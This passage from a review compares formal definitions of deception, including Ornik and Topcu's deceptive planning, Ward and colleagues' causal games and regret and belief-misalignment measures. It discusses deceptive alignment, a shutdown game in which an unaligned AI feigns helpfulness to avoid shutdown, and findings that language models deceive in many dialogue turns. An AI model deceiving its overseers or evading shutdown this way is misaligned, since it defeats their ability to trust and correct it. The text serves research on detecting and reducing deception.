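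The people in these studies presumably did not calculate with exponentials, yet an agent that assumed they did still misled them. An agent can therefore deceive an observer even when its model of that observer is wrong in detail. This makes Liu and colleagues' objection less serious in practice, though it remains correct about optimality. Savas and colleagues do not establish how wrong the model can be before deception fails. Each of their participants saw only one path, so they had no chance to learn how the agent usually behaves.

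### Observers that learn from behaviour

Ornik and Topcu named an observer that uses inverse reinforcement learning as a particularly interesting case for future work. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, including Topcu, studied such observers in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025). They simulated a computer network with five machines, some real and some decoys. The observer studies 500 recordings of the network's behaviour, each 500 steps long, estimates the rewards behind it, and attacks the machine that seems most important.

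Kim and colleagues tested three established learning algorithms as the observer and three aims for the defender. The table shows results for one real machine and four decoys against the neural-network algorithm, with 100 runs per row. The deceptive rows use the settings they identify as sufficient to deceive.

| Defender's aim | Runs in which the observer picked the real machine | Share of the best possible reward kept |
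|---|---|---|
| No deception | 99 or 100 | 100% |
| Make the observer pick any decoy | 0 | about 98% |
| Make the observer pick one particular decoy | 0 | over 99.9% |
| Make the real machine and one decoy look equally important | 36 | over 99.9% |

Giving deception more weight did not always increase it. When the aim was to make the observer pick any decoy, the observer found the real machine in 42 of 100 runs at one of the higher settings.

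Deception reduces the defender's reward very little, partly because a decoy's rewards are only 1 percent of a real machine's. The defender can therefore make the decoys behave in almost any way while losing little reward. The robbers have no decoys and earn nothing while they feint. Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss for each aim. These limits grow in proportion to the weight on deception, and the losses in the simulations were well below them. The limits don't depend on the observer, because the method contains no belief-induced reward. The method changes how often the network visits certain states, and the simulations then test whether this misleads the observer.

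This observer is far more sophisticated than the police in the 2018 model, but it still does not consider that the behaviour it sees may be deceptive. Kim and colleagues leave observers that expect deception to future work.

Cao and colleagues come closer to modelling an observer who learns to expect deception. They start from Ornik and Topcu's model and let the agent and the observer meet 400 times in a row, on grids with five candidate goals. The observer is a neural network first trained only on honest paths. In each meeting, it receives roughly the first half of the agent's path and estimates how likely each goal is. It is then trained on the whole path and the true goal. They repeated the experiment 100 times.

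Liu and colleagues' ambiguity method deceived this observer well at first, but it produces much the same path every time, and the observer gradually learned what that path meant. An agent that adjusted its policy after each meeting also became less effective, because the observer had always changed again by the time the agent responded. Cao and colleagues' own method, which also accounts for how the observer has been changing, kept the estimated probability of the true goal lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer.

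As Ornik and Topcu conceded, a repeated trick stops working on an observer that remembers it. However, the experiment gives both sides information they might lack in practice. A real observer might never find out for certain where the agent was going, and a real agent would rarely learn what the observer had guessed.

Cao and colleagues also added pirates that chase the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer thinks most likely. They ran this test with agents and observers that had already met 50, 200 or 400 times. The more often the two had met, the more often the pirates caught the agent, whichever method it used. The capture rate rose most slowly for Cao and colleagues' method.

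## How the definition compares with others in AI safety

In the experiments so far, the designers wanted their agents to deceive. AI safety researchers mostly worry about AI systems that mislead their users or supervisors without anyone wanting them to. They have written several definitions of deception for that case, and their literature also includes a version of Ornik and Topcu's model.

### How the model reached AI safety

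*AI Deception*, the survey from November 2025, has a section on deceptive reinforcement learning, in which designers train an agent to mislead an observer on purpose. It presents the problem as a "deceptive MDP", made up of

$$(S, A, T, \mathcal{R}, r, \mathcal{B}, L, \gamma)$$

Here $T$ is the transition rule, $r$ is the agent's real reward, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of rewards that the agent might plausibly have, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The belief space $\mathcal{B}$ and the belief-induced reward $L$ already appeared in the 2018 paper, *Deception in Optimal Control*, but the survey credits the model to Lewis and Miller. It cites later work by Savas, Verginis and Topcu but not the 2018 paper. Lewis and Miller do cite that paper and attribute the deceptive MDP to it, so the model reached the survey through their work.

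The restated definition differs slightly from the original. It omits the belief dynamics $f$, so modelling the observer becomes a separate task. It also covers only beliefs about the agent's real reward, which excludes beliefs about the agent's position, such as those in the camouflage example.

The survey contrasts deceptive MDPs with deceptive alignment, in which a model with unintended goals behaves well during training so that its developers will deploy it. Nobody rewards that model for deceiving, whereas a deceptive MDP explicitly includes deception in the objective. The bank robber example doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the robbers are rewarded for time at an unsuspecting bank, never for causing a false belief, and the planner discovers the feint by itself. The contrast fits Lewis and Miller's version better, since it can reward the agent directly using a score of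 how deceived the observer is.

Optimizing for such a score can backfire. Lewis and Miller tested agents against a pirate that chases them, as Cao and colleagues later did. On grid maps, the pirate caught honest agents in 64.5 percent of runs and agents trained to keep it uncertain about their goal in 54 percent, a smaller difference than Lewis and Miller had expected. Some deceptive moves made the true goal seem less likely to the pirate but didn't change where it went, so the agent lost time without benefit.

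### Incentives to deceive

Most definitions from AI safety can't be applied to the robbers' detour as it stands, because the police in the 2018 model take no actions and have no payoff. Suppose the police have one patrol car, which they send to the bank they think the robbers will target. They get a payoff of 1 if the car is at the target bank when the robbers arrive and 0 otherwise. The robbers want the eastern bank but first feint toward the western one.

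Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, wanted a definition that didn't mention beliefs, because it is contentious whether AI systems have any. Their main example is a shutdown game. An AI is either aligned with a human's preferences ($V=1$) or not ($V=-1$), with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. It either helps humans ($D_S=1$) or refuses ($D_S=-1$). The human sees this choice and either leaves the AI running ($D_T=1$) or shuts it down ($D_T=-1$). The AI's payoff $U_S$ and the human's payoff $U_T$ are

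$$U_S = V D_S + 10 D_T \qquad\qquad U_T = V D_T$$

If the human shuts down any AI that refuses to help, an unaligned AI gets $-9$ for refusing and 9 for helping. Every AI therefore helps, and the human never shuts one down. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, since neither side can gain by changing its own. At such an equilibrium, the AI has an incentive to deceive the human about $V$ if three things hold:

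- The AI influences the human's decision. If it switched to some worse policy, such as helping only when aligned, the human would respond differently.
- The influence works only by way of what the human can infer about $V$. If the human could see $V$, the AI would have no such influence.
- The human acts differently from how they would if they could see $V$.

All three hold here. Ward and colleagues also prove that a truthful policy is best for the human if the AI affects the human's payoff only through the human's decision. In the shutdown game, the human gets a payoff of 1 against a truthful AI and an average of 0 against the deceptive one.

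Ward and colleagues' definition covers some cases that Ornik and Topcu's does not. In one, an AI earns its reward by reporting a diamond's location in coordinates too precise for its human operator to understand. The operator can't tell whether the diamond is still in the vault, so the AI has an incentive to deceive as a side effect of being accurate. This isn't deception under the 2018 definition because the AI's reward doesn't depend on what the operator believes. The honest courier, however, is deceptive under the 2018 definition but not under Ward and colleagues', because the guards do just what they would do if they could see the truth.

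This definition doesn't determine whether the robbers' detour is deceptive, even with a patrol car, because the definition applies only at an equilibrium and the police in the 2018 model follow a fixed rule. Police who knew the robbers' policy and responded to it would see that the robbers settle only at their real target, and would keep the car there. To apply the definition, one would have to replace the fixed rule with a best response and solve the resulting game.

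### Intention and false belief

A later definition from the same line of research brings belief and intention back in, but tests for both through behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set it out for causal games, which are games drawn as a diagram of what causes what. An agent $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition $\varphi$ if:

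- $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision,
- $T$ believes $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is false, and
- $S$ does not believe $\varphi$.

An agent believes $\varphi$ if it acts as though it had seen that $\varphi$ was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that $\varphi$ was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been content with a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

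In their example, a war game, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and chooses to defend or retreat. Its opponent sees the choice but not the strength, and wants to attack only a weak army. The army earns 2 if the opponent holds off, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. A weak army that retreats is attacked and earns 1, while a weak army that defends earns 2. So the army defends whether it is strong or weak, and the opponent never attacks. When the army is weak, the opponent acts as it would against an army it knew to be strong, but would have attacked had it known the truth. The army intends this, since a weak army would rather retreat if the opponent were certain to hold off whatever the army did.

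The opponent in this game knows the army's policy and correctly puts the chance that the army is strong at 90 percent. Ettinger and Jehiel argued that a player who makes no mistake in reasoning cannot be deceived in their sense. Under the causal-game definition, the opponent can be deceived, because acting on a 90 percent probability counts as belief.

The robbers' detour counts as deception under this test if the police have a car that they would send east on learning the truth. The police instead send it west, so they falsely believe that the western bank is the target, and the robbers do not believe this. The robbers also intend to make the police send the car west, because they would skip the detour and save time if it were certain to go there anyway. Robbers who took the same route to avoid roadworks would not be deceptive under this test, because they would take it wherever the car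 went. They are not deceptive under the 2018 definition either, like the gang that drove north out of habit. The two definitions differ on robbers who merely keep the police at fifty-fifty between the two banks. If the police then act on neither possibility, they have no false belief, so this test does not count the robbers as deceptive.

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to block deception during training. Their "shield" checks each new policy in every possible situation and accepts it only if it never deceives. They compared the shield with a method that trains the agent as if it had no influence on the target. Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game. In a second game, the agent can earn rewards only by influencing the target's bet. There, the shielded agent learned to report honestly, while the agent trained with the other method learned nothing. The shield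 is practical only in very small games because it has to check every situation.

### Measuring the effect on the listener

Other researchers measure deception by its effect on the person deceived. In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) imagine Sam, who is selling a house, and Luca, who must decide whether to view it. They argue that checking Sam's statements for falsehood isn't enough. True statements can mislead, leaving things out is often unavoidable, and a false statement can even bring Luca closer to the truth. They measure Luca's regret instead:

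$$\text{regret} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_L\Big]}_{\text{acting on prior beliefs}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_L\Big]}_{\text{acting after hearing Sam}}$$

Here $r_L$ is the listener's reward, which can represent success at the task, accuracy of belief, or both. Sam is deceptive if the regret is positive, meaning that Luca would have done better without meeting Sam, and altruistic if it is negative. This definition follows their text, but their printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would classify every helpful speaker as deceptive.

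This measure applies to the robbers only if the example includes the patrol car and a payoff for where the police send it. Police who consider the banks equally likely and toss a coin earn 0.5 on average. After the feint they send the car west and earn 0, so their regret is 0.5 and the robbers count as deceptive. If the robbers had driven straight to the eastern bank and revealed their target, the regret would have been $-0.5$, and the measure would have classified them as altruistic even if they were only clumsy. If the police had suspected the western bank from the start, the regret would be 0, even if only the feint kept them from discovering their mistake.

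Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether the measure matches ordinary judgement by asking 50 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in 1,500 interactions. The correlation between the ratings and a combined measure of belief and task regret was 0.70 for house sales, 0.37 for nutrition advice and 0.48 for small talk between colleagues. A correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings, and 0.37 for about a seventh. The weights in the combined measure came from a regression, which favours it over either part alone. In the house sales, the correlation was 0.67 for belief regret alone and 0.34 for task regret alone, so people seem to have responded more to what the buyer came to believe than to what the buyer lost.

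Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, therefore moved to a measure of belief alone. If $\phi$ is a list of facts, each 1 if true and 0 if false, and $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's $n$ utterances, the belief misalignment is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

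The double bars denote the sum of the listener's errors over all the facts. If a house has no garage, and one remark by the seller raises the buyer's confidence that it has one from 50 to 90 percent, the score is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$.

This measure requires only that the police's beliefs be expressed as probabilities, so it works without a patrol car. If the feint lowers their probability for the eastern bank from 0.5 to 0.1, it also scores 0.4. But the formula compares only the first belief with the last, so the score depends on when the measurement stops. If it stops after the robbers have stood at the eastern bank long enough for the police to be sure, the error is 0 and the whole run gets a negative score, as if the robbers had been informing the police throughout.

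Twenty people rated 60 dialogues between language models, covering house sales, nutrition advice, charity appeals and bargaining. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings, compared with 0.672 for asking another language model whether each utterance was deceptive. A measure called deceptive regret reached 0.738. This measure, which is different from the 2024 one, records how much the listener's beliefs move, in either direction, and ignores reward. With so few dialogues, belief misalignment's lead of 0.05 over deceptive regret could easily be chance.

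Abdulhai and colleagues also report that eight language models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3.1, deceived in about 26 percent of turns without being told to. This figure seems to be based on the judging model's labels rather than on belief misalignment, since it matches the average share of utterances that model labelled deceptive. They then trained a small Llama model with belief misalignment as a penalty. On house sales, its belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, which gives the 77.6 percent reduction they report. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Because the same measure was used as both the penalty and the test, the reduction doesn't show how honest people would find the trained model.

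Ornik and Topcu's paper contains no comparable test. In the later studies with human observers, participants had to guess the agent's goal, not judge whether its behaviour was deceptive.

### Signals that benefit the sender

*AI Deception* takes its definition from research on animal signals, not from the deceptive MDP. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that doesn't match the sender's, acts rationally on it, and thereby gives the sender an actual or potential benefit. The survey's informal summary refers to false beliefs, but the formal condition allows the receiver's belief to be true. For example, a seller who wrongly believes that a house is damp deceives the buyer by saying that it is dry, even though the statement is true.

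Under this definition, the robbers deceive the police once the police have a patrol car to send. The police believe "west" where the robbers believe "east", sending the car west is rational given the police's belief, and the robbers benefit. The definition requires the police's choice to be rational given their belief, but it doesn't require measuring their payoff.

The survey also lists three observable signs that separate deception from honest error. The false signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. An investigator can check for these signs by experiment without deciding whether the system has intentions, so this definition is the most practical of the six for detecting deception.

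| Definition | False belief | Intention | Harm to the deceived | What the belief is about | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornik and Topcu | Not required | Not required, but the agent must use what it knows about the observer | Not required | The agent, such as its goal or position | Planning |
| Ward and colleagues | Not mentioned, but the target must act differently from one who sees the truth | Not required | Not required | Any variable in the game | Detecting bad incentives in a design |
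| Sahbane and colleagues | Required | Required | Not required | Any proposition | Assigning responsibility |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, regret | Depends on the reward chosen | Not required | Required | The state of the world | Detecting harm |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, belief misalignment | Beliefs must move away from the truth | Not required | Not required | Facts with known answers | Training |
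| *AI Deception* | Must differ from the sender's belief | Not required | Not required, but the sender must stand to gain | Any underlying state | Detecting deceptive behaviour |

### Beliefs about goals and beliefs about facts

Lewis and Miller, drawing on work by Danaher, separate deception about the outside world from deception about the agent's own internal state. They regard misleading people about the world as a problem in itself, but think hiding one's own state may be acceptable, depending on the motive. It is acceptable, for example, for a military convoy to conceal its destination. In the shutdown game, the AI also hides a fact about its internal state, which is that it is unaligned.

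The distinction also affects measurement, because belief misalignment can be computed only when the true answer is known. Whoever writes the dialogue about a house knows whether it has a garage, so $\phi$ is available. Often nobody knows an AI system's true goals, so belief misalignment cannot be computed for beliefs about them, although deception about goals may be the kind that matters most. The 2018 model avoids this problem because its user specifies the agent's reward at the start. That is reasonable for planning a convoy's route, but it means the model cannot be used on its own to discover an unfamiliar system's goals.

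Tests that refer to the deceiver's beliefs face a related obstacle, because it is hard to establish what a language model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that whether a model is deceiving strategically, or only playing a role, depends on what it believes about its situation. The paper adopts a pragmatic standard, on which a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour, but finds even this hard to apply to language models. The test of belief in causal games also relies on behaviour. It works in the war game because the payoffs determine what each side would do in every situation, but there are no such payoffs from which to work out what a language model would do.

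Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows that behaviour alone can easily mislead an investigator. A machine that tossed one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, even though the denial's effect on anyone played no part in the decision. Shkolnikov therefore recommends comparing two kinds of lie: denying a trade that took place and admitting one that didn't. Only the denial protects the gains, so if a model favours falsehood only in that case, this is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone is part of the cause. In experiments on two families of language models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without any such mechanism, but what the recipient knew could also directly affect a model's preference for deceiving.

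The 2018 model allows a similar comparison, since the robbers drop the detour once their reward no longer depends on what the police believe.

Shkolnikov adds that even a genuine mechanism of this kind doesn't show that the model came up with the objective, which may have come from its training or instructions. In the robbers' case, whoever wrote $L$ gave them the objective, and the planning algorithm found the feint. The intention test from causal games can establish that the robbers meant to draw the police away, but deciding how much of the responsibility lies with whoever wrote $L$ requires evidence from outside the model.
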